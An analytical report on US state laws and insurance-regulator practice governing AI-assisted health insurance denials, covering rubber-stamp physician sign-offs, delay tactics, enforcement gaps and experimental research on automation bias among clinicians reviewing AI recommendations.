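Suppose an insurer's software prepares a denial for lack of medical necessity, and a doctor with the right license and specialty signs it after two seconds without opening the patient's record. Some of these laws clearly forbid this, but others may allow it.

The outcome is least certain under laws that bar AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, as the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) does. If "sole" means that no person took part, the doctor's signature makes the denial legal. If it means that only the software's output supported the decision, the denial is illegal even with the signature, because signing adds no reason for it. Nebraska's wording fits the second, stricter meaning better, since the basis of a decision is the reason for it, not who took part.

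Even under the stricter meaning, the insurer needs only one other ground for the denial. The doctor might have glanced at the diagnosis code or remembered the coverage policy. A regulator would then have to prove what the doctor considered during those two seconds. Nebraska's clause also covers only an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", which the act doesn't define, so a fixed list of codes probably falls outside it.

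A rule that a clinician must decide has a similar weakness, because a signature looks like a decision even if the clinician didn't review the claim. The best argument against accepting a signature alone comes from the Cigna case, where Judge Drozd refused to treat a click as a medical director's decision. But he ruled at an early stage of the case and was interpreting an insurance plan's language and California's older statute. Courts in other states may read their own laws differently.

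Georgia's version may be the easiest to satisfy. A clinical peer must participate in the review, and AI may not supersede that person's judgment. A doctor who signs off without thinking has arguably participated, and the AI has not superseded the doctor's judgment because the doctor never formed one.

The Texas Legislature chose stricter words. If the doctor added nothing, an insurer can hardly deny that the software made the decision at least "partly". The law's definition of an automated decision system also includes one that only suggests or recommends an outcome. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred insurers from using such a system to "suggest, recommend" or assist in making a denial. Lawmakers removed those words, so the insurer's best reply is that they meant to allow recommendations. The insurer can also point to the exception for "administrative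 support", which the law does not define. The two-second signature is probably illegal in Texas, but a denial that software recommends may well be legal if a doctor seriously considers it first.

The signature is almost certainly illegal in Arizona. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial on medical grounds, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". This covers recommendations from nurses and outside companies as well as programs, so applying the rule doesn't require deciding what counts as AI. Utah's law has nearly the same rule for prior authorization.

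Arizona's law is still weaker than it might have been. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, one House version prohibited using AI to deny care on medical grounds. Another House summary, *HB 2175*, describes a rule that classified a denial without individual review as unprofessional conduct, which could have put the doctor's license at risk. Neither rule is in the final text. The law also requires the medical director to review "the denial" rather than the patient's record, so a doctor who spends a minute reading the software's explanation could claim to have complied.

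A two-second signature is most clearly illegal where the reviewer must consider specified records, as in California and Washington, because nobody can review a clinical history in two seconds. A regulator only has to show that the doctor never opened the record, not what the doctor was thinking. A proposal before the Louisiana Legislature was more explicit, requiring the signature of a licensed physician "who personally reviewed the medical record". Neither California's nor Washington's rule clearly settles whether a doctor may read a software-written summary instead of the record, and disputes over that are likely to be more common than disputes over two-second signatures.

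Rules about which records the software must use don't require the doctor to read them. An insurer in Alabama would meet the requirement in the table even if the program analyzed the whole file and the doctor looked at none of it.

Disclosure and reporting rules also don't ensure that doctors review denials carefully. Nebraska requires insurers to disclose on their websites that they use AI, but an insurer can do this and still let its doctors sign denials as quickly as they like. Maryland insurers must report whether software was used in making a denial, and Washington insurers must report what share of their prior authorization denials AI aided. Neither requirement measures how long a doctor spent on the file.

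Someone outside the insurer would have great difficulty discovering that a doctor spent two seconds on a denial. The patient receives a letter with reasons and perhaps a doctor's name. ProPublica knew how fast Cigna's doctors worked only because it had internal documents. In California, the treating doctor has a somewhat better chance of finding out. A denial sent to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the treating doctor can call and ask what that person read.

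Regulators in California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas can inspect the software or its use. In Texas the commissioner may audit the insurer's "use" of an automated system, which should include what doctors did with its output. But none of the four laws requires insurers to record whether a reviewer opened the file or how long it stayed open, so an auditor would have to rely on whatever logs the insurer keeps. Arizona's two new sections contain no audit power, reporting duty or penalty, so a violation there would probably come to light through a complaint, a lawsuit or an employee who discloses it.

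Nebraska also tries to remove one reason for signing denials too quickly. Insurers may not pay review companies based on how many denials they issue, and individual reviewers may not be rewarded or penalized for their number of denials. This would forbid a payment formula like WISeR's in state-regulated plans. It might not have stopped Cigna's monthly scorecards, which measured speed, or naviHealth's target for the length of patients' stays.

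### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also uses the word "solely". It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this covers in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau.

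A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which scores how likely a person is to repay. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that it only supplied information to lenders, who made their own decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score.

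The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would have no protection at the step that mattered, because the bureau could say that it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Under this test, a decision can count as automated even if a person makes the final call. A court would ask how far the person's decision followed from the machine's output. If software recommends 1,000 denials and doctors sign every decision but change only five, they have evidently drawn strongly on the software. If clinicians in the WISeR pilot in Texas approved 58 percent of the requests that the software had not, as one reading of the figures suggests, the same test would favor the company. A regulator could apply the test by collecting override rates, without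 having to find out what any doctor was thinking.

A low override rate is limited evidence, however, because a doctor who studies every file carefully will also change few recommendations if the software is excellent. The rate would need to be read together with the time spent on each file, or checked by having independent doctors review a sample. The Court also didn't define "strongly". SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so applying the ruling to a program and a doctor inside one insurer extends it to a situation the judges did not consider.

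Even where the ruling applies, European law still allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a statute authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented, with tighter conditions for health data. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The ruling has no force in the United States, but an American court or regulator could borrow its reasoning to interpret "sole basis".

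### Delays and repeated requests for documents

An insurer can withhold care without denying it. For example, software might mark a request for knee surgery as incomplete and prompt the clinic for the X-ray report. When the clinic sends it, the software prompts for physical therapy notes, and a week later for older notes. Nobody has signed a denial, so the patient has nothing to appeal.

The new laws in Texas and Arizona don't address delay. Texas defines an adverse determination as a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and Arizona's rule applies before an insurer denies a claim or a request. California, Maryland, Nebraska and Iowa include delay in their limits on software, as does Washington, according to Becker's. But in Nebraska and Iowa a delay breaks the rule only if AI was its sole basis, so an insurer might avoid a violation by having a clerk press "send"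 on the software's request for documents.

In California, software may not delay care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer would probably answer that asking for a missing document is clerical work. That is convincing for a missing birth date, but much less so for therapy notes, which the insurer wants in order to judge whether surgery is needed. A plan may also request only the information "reasonably necessary" for the decision, whether a person or software sends the request.

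California gives a plan five business days to decide an ordinary request and at most 72 hours to decide an urgent one. Both periods start when the plan has received the necessary information it asked for, so each new question can postpone the start. If the plan can't decide in time, it must write to the provider and the patient, list what is missing and give an expected decision date. A written notice of delay to the provider must also name the professional responsible, which the plan can't do if software alone caused the delay.

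Nebraska has the strongest remedy. If an insurer misses its deadline of seven days, or 72 hours for urgent care, the treatment counts as authorized, and the clinic doesn't need to prove anything about AI. The urgent deadline falls to 48 hours in 2028. The weakness is again that the clock starts only when the insurer has "all necessary information". Nebraska partly addresses this by requiring insurers to state clearly on their websites what documents they need, so a clinic that has sent everything on the list can argue that the clock has started.

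Repeated requests are easier to discover than a hasty signature because the clinic has the dated letters and can show a regulator that the insurer asked for the same notes twice. But the clinic can't see whether a person or a program chose to ask, and in Nebraska and Iowa the AI clause depends on that.

### Plans that states cannot reach

These laws mainly protect people who buy their own policy or whose employer buys coverage from an insurer. They do not apply to self-insured employer plans.

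ERISA overrides state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans, with an exception for laws that regulate insurance. That exception allowed Judge Drozd to apply California's rule about clinicians in the Cigna case. But ERISA also prevents states from treating a self-insured employer plan as an insurance company, so the exception doesn't extend to those plans. SB 1120 would protect a Californian whose employer bought a policy from Cigna, but not one whose employer pays claims from its own funds, even if both had identical Cigna cards and received identical denials. Patients often don't know which kind of plan they have.

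The federal government can act where states can't. KFF describes a recent case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity for each patient. The company's settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The department relied on ERISA's general duties, which apply whether or not the software is AI but had not been enough to prevent the practice.

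CMS, not state insurance law, regulates Medicare Advantage plans on these questions, which is also why Judge Tunheim dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth. State insurance laws do not govern WISeR either, because traditional Medicare is a federal program. Three of the six pilot states, Arizona, Texas and Washington, now have laws of the kind described here, but Arizona's requirement of independent judgment does not protect an 80-year-old in Phoenix whose request goes through WISeR.

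States run Medicaid with federal money and under federal conditions, so California applies SB 1120 to its Medicaid managed care plans only if it obtains any federal approval it needs and doing so does not put federal funding at risk.

None of the twelve laws would therefore have prevented UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict or the problems in WISeR, though some could have covered part of the Cigna dispute. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that it is unclear how much effect the state laws will have, partly because of self-insured plans.

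### The executive order of December 2025

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, which set up a task force in the Department of Justice to sue states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy. In a framework published later, the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to consumers. KFF notes that the framework has no recommendations specific to health insurance, so a law like SB 1120 could be overridden or left in force.

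The order has not repealed any of the state laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, though the threat of a federal lawsuit puts pressure on states. To strike down a state law, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. If no such statute exists, Congress would have to pass one first, and as of May 2026 it had passed no significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

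States kept legislating after the order, passing all seven of the 2026 laws, and Washington's and Iowa's took effect on schedule. Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah, all with Republican legislatures, were among the seven. Voters' concern about AI helps explain this. In a Fox News poll from the month of the order, cited by KFF Health News, 63 percent of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, including just over three in five Republicans. The order may still have discouraged some bills or led lawmakers to weaken them, but bills had also failed or lost their strictest clauses before it, as in Connecticut, Arizona and Texas.

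Arizona's law may be the safest from a federal challenge. It regulates how medical directors do their job and does not mention software, so the Justice Department would find it hard to describe as a law about AI. In California, the parts of SB 1120 that regulate the software itself, such as inspection and accuracy reviews, are more vulnerable than the older rule that a clinician must decide.

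## What insurance regulators can inspect

A law against automated denials works only if someone checks how insurers decide claims. In most states that is the insurance department's job, though in California a separate agency, the Department of Managed Health Care, supervises most health plans. These regulators can demand far more from an insurer than a patient can. But their usual methods date from a time when a person decided each claim, and are better at finding late or unexplained denials than denials that a doctor signed without reading the file.

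### Complaints, data calls and examinations

A department often first hears of a problem through a patient's complaint. It asks the insurer to explain the denial, and an official compares the answer with the policy and state law. This can correct a single mistake, and several complaints about one treatment can start a wider inquiry. But patients rarely know that software recommended a denial, so their complaints rarely mention it. Complaints are also getting harder to sort. In August 2026, a staff member of the NAIC, the regulators' national organization, remarked that consumers increasingly use AI to write complaints, which can obscure the underlying problem (NAIC 2026, minutes).

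In a data call, the department orders insurers to report figures in a fixed format. Most states take part in an annual data call, the Market Conduct Annual Statement, in which health insurers report numbers such as claims received and denied. A sudden rise in denials can prompt questions, but only if the reporting categories are narrow enough to show it. UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities, for example, rose ninefold while its overall rate barely changed.

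Regulators inspect claims most closely in a market conduct examination. Examiners ask the insurer for a list of its claims over a certain period, draw a random sample and read each file. They check whether the insurer answered on time, gave a reason, cited the right part of the policy and kept documents that support the decision. They then calculate the percentage of files with errors. If it exceeds 7 percent, the benchmark for claims in the NAIC's handbook for these examinations, examiners treat the errors as a general practice rather than isolated mistakes. The regulator can then fine the insurer or order it to change its procedures and reopen claims.

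### How an examination might have gone at Cigna

In early 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 300,000 PxDx denials in two months. By Cigna's account, those denials were less than 1 percent of all its claims, so a random sample of 100 claims from that period would have included fewer than one on average. To learn anything about PxDx, examiners would have had to know it existed and sample its denials separately.

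Even then, most files might have looked fine to examiners who checked only that the paperwork was complete and on time. Each would have held a bill with two codes, a coverage policy and a letter with a doctor's name on it, and the codes would not have matched Cigna's list. The examiners could have found cases like Nick van Terheyden's, in which the test was necessary, by obtaining the patients' medical records and having a clinician read them.

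Such a sample would have shown almost nothing about the speed of the reviews. If the doctors signed in batches of 50, then 100 files drawn at random from 300,000 would on average include fewer than one pair from the same batch, so the signature times would look ordinary. A complete list of signatures would have exposed the practice immediately, because it would have shown that one doctor signed 121,000 of the denials, nearly 3,000 per working day.

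The 7 percent benchmark also allows many wrongful denials when an insurer denies claims in bulk. Even if examiners counted every wrongful denial as an error, an insurer could wrongly deny 21,000 of 300,000 claims and stay within the benchmark.

A forecasting program like nH Predict would leave more in the file, including the forecast, the case manager's notes and the doctor's reasons. A clinician could judge from these whether the patient was ready to go home. But naviHealth's 1 percent target appeared in training material and staff goals, which aren't part of a patient's claim file. Examiners would have to ask for those separately.

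### The model bulletin

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's commissioner can issue to insurers in that state. The bulletin calls for a written AI program that, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, should cover governance, notice to consumers, risk management and internal controls, vendors, and answers to regulators' questions. It also calls for insurers to validate, test and later retest their AI systems, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*.

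The bulletin's treatment of vendors matters because an insurer that buys its software may know little about how it works. Under the 2023 draft, regulators could ask for the insurer's vendor contracts, the checks it made before choosing vendors, its audits of whether they met their obligations, and records of validation, testing and auditing, according to JD Supra's *NAIC releases highly-anticipated draft model bulletin on artificial intelligence systems*. One early dispute was whether vendors would agree to answer to 50 insurance departments.

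Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called the bulletin "interpretive" when the NAIC adopted it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. It is not a model law or a regulation, so a department probably can't fine an insurer just for having no written program. The department would have to show that the insurer broke an existing law, such as the state's statute on unfair claims practices. The bulletin is more useful for getting information. An insurer that has never tested its software will have trouble explaining to an examiner how it knows its denials are correct.

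States adopted the bulletin quickly at first and then nearly stopped. Quarles counted 24 adopting states by March 2025. In June 2026, Fred Karlinsky, an insurance lawyer, said during a panel discussion with regulators that 25 states had adopted it, according to NAIC (2026) minutes. Some other states have their own rules or guidance.

Connecticut adopted the bulletin in February 2024 and may now go further. On December 4, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a proposal that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

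### The evaluation tool and its pilot

The bulletin describes what insurers should prepare but gives examiners little help in judging insurers' answers. In the summer of 2025, an NAIC working group therefore proposed a questionnaire for regulators, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Regulators can choose whether to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

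Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to NAIC (2026) minutes from that month, most chose between one and ten insurers, and they chose more property, casualty and life insurers than health insurers. The pilot therefore probably tested the questions on medical denials less than the others. Some states used the questionnaire in an examination they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate inquiry.

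It has four parts, which the NAIC calls exhibits. A department can stop after the first if the answers suggest little risk.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of its business, including claims and utilization review, and what they do |
| B | Its AI program, including how it tests models and oversees vendors |
| C | The purpose, type, development, risks and limitations of each high-risk model |
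| D | The kinds of data its models use |

The August 2026 draft from the NAIC (2026) covers models that "augment or automate decision-making" about consumers. It should therefore cover a program that only recommends denials, even though a doctor signs them. The draft is broader than the "sole basis" laws in Nebraska and Iowa.

It is less clear whether a list of codes like PxDx counts. At the June meeting, Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, asked whether rules-based models were in scope. Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator who reports on the pilot, answered only that the group would consider written comments on the definitions. If such lists are out of scope, the questionnaire will have the same gap as the NAIC's earlier survey.

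Exhibit B has the most useful question about denials. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer must say whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Cigna could have answered the first part truthfully by saying that a doctor signs every PxDx denial. Its answer on volume would have been more revealing, because an examiner who saw hundreds of thousands of denials and only a few doctors would have reason to investigate. But the question does not cover how long reviewers spend on a file or how many recommendations they change.

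Regulators have reason to distrust general assurances about human review. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, told the working group in August that the answer he hears most consistently about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He has seen little documentation of it. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Such a case would be better evidence than an assurance, but an insurer that denies hundreds of thousands of claims can probably find one that a doctor changed. The override rate, meaning the share of results that reviewers change, would be much harder to cherry-pick.

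Human involvement can also be the wrong thing to measure. Michael Yaworsky, Florida's insurance commissioner, described a scenario to an NAIC committee in which a health insurer got more accurate results from a nearly fully automated process than from its usual one. Most people he discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. He gave no figures, according to the NAIC minutes, so the scenario is not evidence that automation is more accurate. But a regulator in that scenario who asked only about human involvement would favor the less accurate process.

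### What the pilot produced

Most of what the NAIC has published about the pilot concerns the questionnaire rather than the insurers. Regulators found that AI use varied widely among companies and types of insurance, and that some questions and definitions needed to be clearer, so they revised the questionnaire. According to the summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, regulators use the new draft to explicitly request a list of the insurer's models, ask how the company can explain a model's recommendations, and define agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself. The working group planned to put a final version to a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting in mid-November 2026.

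The public won't see insurers' individual answers. Under the draft, the answers are confidential as far as each state's law provides, and the Iowa and Pennsylvania commissioners gave similar assurances when an industry representative asked. Confidentiality may make insurers more candid, but it also prevents patients and their doctors from using the answers to contest a denial.

Eight trade associations, including AHIP and NAMIC, objected to the pilot before it began. They complained in a joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025), that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no fixed length, and could lead to penalties based on an unfinished questionnaire. They wanted companies to volunteer and regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool, as in three earlier NAIC pilots.

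The complaint about penalties is reasonable, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to answer vaguely, and the NAIC had promised in its earlier survey not to use answers to judge compliance. Voluntary participation is harder to defend, because the insurers with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer, and regulators would learn mainly how well-run companies answer. The working group met some of the other requests. It named the states, set an end date of September 2026 and arranged for states to coordinate their inquiries to companies in the same group.

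Companies have also objected to the content. One set of comments collected by the NAIC called for dropping Exhibit D because filling it in would take too much manual work. The August draft keeps it but lets regulators adapt it to the type of insurance.

### Outside vendors

A mistake in one vendor's program can affect many insurers at once. The vendor naviHealth, for example, handled half of the nursing-facility requests that the inspector general studied. Imsirovic pointed out that a vendor's update can also change how a system behaves when the insurer has changed nothing.

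A second NAIC working group is drafting rules for vendors of data and models. Its main goal is to give regulators the access to these products they need to supervise how insurers use them, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organization of life and health insurance guaranty associations. Vendors would have to register, which would let regulators keep track of them and set minimum standards for their governance. In March 2026 the group expected to keep the registration requirement but was considering narrowing it, according to Mondaq.

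The draft applies only to pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, so it wouldn't cover health claims. It had drawn 11 comment letters by August. Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, that confidentiality might vary from state to state, and that the rules would duplicate existing oversight. If the draft later becomes a model for health insurance, the same disputes will probably return, with patients' medical records adding to the concern about confidentiality.

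### Enforcement and published figures

By May 2025, 24 states had adopted the bulletin, but Holland & Knight (2025) saw no sign yet of significant enforcement in those states. State departments could act without a rule about AI by relying on older laws, as the Department of Labor did in its settlement over bulk denials. Maryland's regulator pointed to one such law when it commented on Cigna.

Fines may not change much even when a department imposes them. Large insurers can easily absorb them, according to *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* (Chatlani, 2025). An order to reopen every affected claim could cost an insurer far more and would also help the patients.

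Pennsylvania has instead made it easier to overturn individual denials. Since January 2024, patients in state-regulated plans have been able to request an independent review through an online form, and the insurer must pay if the reviewer sides with them. In the first year, reviewers overturned 259 of 517 denials, or half. Like other appeal results, these figures don't give the overall rate of wrongful denials. They also don't show regulators whether software contributed to the denials under review.

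Reports on AI-aided denials could fill part of that gap. Maryland's and Washington's reporting requirements are both recent, and Washington's can't yet have produced a full year of figures. A raw count would be hard to interpret, because software that contributed to 80 percent of an insurer's denials might have recommended all of those denials or only summarized the files. A department could learn more by comparing how often appeals reverse AI-aided denials and other denials of the same treatment, if patients appeal both kinds about equally often.

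## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Laws that require a human decision depend on the reviewer noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice, usually by giving doctors a mixture of right and wrong advice. Good software reduced the doctors' mistakes overall, but the doctors accepted many of its wrong answers, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own.

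### Doctors who received wrong advice from a language model

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received error-free advice. For the other half, researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

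Wrong advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points on the cases where it appeared, because the 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. About 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The model, GPT-4o, is now well out of date, but this hardly affects the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

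The trial compared wrong advice with right advice but had no group that worked without advice, which is an important weakness. Some doctors who got a case wrong after wrong advice might have got it wrong alone too, so part of the gap may come from not receiving the right advice rather than from being misled.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by first recording each doctor's own answer. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers did not plant any errors, but CORA was wrong on about one question in eight.

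The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. How well they checked the software, though, depends on the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these and changed it in 17.

Doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without proving the answer, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this was the case. A proposed denial that quotes the coverage policy could mislead a medical director in the same way.

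The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already partly persuaded may have rated them generously. The citations may therefore have caused less of the difference than they appear to have.

The doctors who used CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone, which somewhat supports the argument that more human involvement does not always make decisions more accurate. The doctors were still useful, because they rejected 31 errors that would have gone through if CORA had decided alone.

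### Earlier studies of automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias among pilots and later found it in medicine. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor who signs a wrongful denial that software proposed makes an error of commission.

In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced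 radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they are with no advice. In a simulated diagnostic study described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the accuracy of 223 health professionals fell significantly below their baseline when the AI was wrong. In older research on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, incorrect marks led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

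People also follow bad advice from other people. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. If this holds in insurance, a nurse's draft denial could mislead a medical director as easily as an AI's could, and it makes sense for Arizona's law to cover recommendations from any source.

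### Why a reviewer accepts a wrong answer

Checking a recommendation properly can take almost as much work as making the decision from scratch, and the recommendation is usually right. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. If that explanation is correct, we would expect reviewers to become less careful as errors become rarer, since someone who has just read 99 correct denials has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

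In the experiments described here, the share of wrong recommendations ranged from about one in eight to more than half, so the results can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch if the software were wrong once in a hundred cases. More accurate software would leave fewer errors to catch, but the reviewer might catch a smaller share of them.

People also miss some kinds of errors much more often than others. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. Four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong. Participants caught 82 percent of simple copying errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what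 counts as an emission. A claims reviewer is similarly more likely to notice a wrong birth date than a misapplied coverage rule.

Anchoring makes this worse, because people who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it even if they mean to judge for themselves. A medical director who opens a file with a draft denial will naturally ask whether the stated reason is sound, and may never look for a reason to approve the claim.

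Time pressure probably matters too, though the evidence is not entirely clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while right advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29. When the experts had to hurry, the 7 percent rate stayed about the same, but their estimates were less accurate. That rate understates the risk from wrong advice because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments. None of these experiments imitated the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna.

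Finally, disagreeing often takes more effort than agreeing. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures than the other half did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower.

In claims review, those two kinds of mistake hurt different people. If a reviewer accepts a wrong denial, the patient pays for the care or goes without it, while overturning a correct denial costs the insurer money. A system that lets a doctor deny with one click but requires a written explanation for an approval will tend to favor the insurer, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Reviewers' job requirements can also discourage them from disagreeing with the system, as naviHealth's targets did for its case managers.

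### The missing experiments on insurance staff

No published experiment appears to have tested whether claims adjusters catch wrong recommendations, and none of the experiments described here involved doctors who review denials for insurers. The closest study, *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), is based on interviews with insurance staff who used AI to classify text about claims. It did not measure how many errors they caught.

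All but one of the participants were largely unaware that the system used machine learning and thought it matched keywords. Some added particular words to their notes because they believed this would improve its predictions. Participants wanted explanations of the predictions but said they would not have time to read them in every case. One participant did not trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly. Such trust is a risk wherever several people handle a file, as at naviHealth, because each person may assume that someone else is checking it.

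It is hard to say whether medical directors would do better or worse than the doctors in the experiments. The directors know the coverage criteria well and see similar cases every day, but they also handle far more files, work for a company with a stake in the decision, and seldom learn that a denial was wrong, because few patients appeal.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as Nebraska's law on denials does. Others tell staff they may depart from the algorithm, and still others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

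Green objects that all these policies assume people can reliably check an algorithm's recommendations, although research suggests they can't. The rules may make a bad algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate program on its own can point to the employee who makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the employee takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

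Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show with evidence that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of human oversight works, and the public could review the agency's case. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises similar doubts about recent American policy, which has made human review the default safeguard.

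The argument carries over fairly well from government to insurance, where Cigna defended PxDx by pointing to its medical directors. But the experiments don't show that human oversight is useless, since the doctors who used CORA resisted nearly two-thirds of the errors that could have misled them. It is also hard to test whether oversight rules help bad algorithms spread, because nobody knows which programs insurers would have abandoned without the rules.

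### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20 for risk, but a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

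The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation if the true score was higher and around 30 percent otherwise. Their suspicions were often right. After investigating, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

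Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The program marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They were more skeptical of cases the program had marked by mistake, but still investigated 57 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of all marked cases.

Before the program was introduced, the workers investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have marked. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of the cases it marked, so they had not simply ignored it.

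De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers caught so many errors. The workers had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family's records in a separate system that still held the right information. They had learned to judge cases before the program existed. They saw only a number, without a persuasive explanation, and in most cases they were free to disagree with it. The researchers could not test which of these reasons mattered most, because they studied past decisions rather than running an experiment. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly off, and a "true" score was still a prediction.

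By these standards, Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked the information to catch errors. UnitedHealth's staff had that information but were under pressure to keep to the forecasts. Information can't help much if reviewers risk their jobs by using it.

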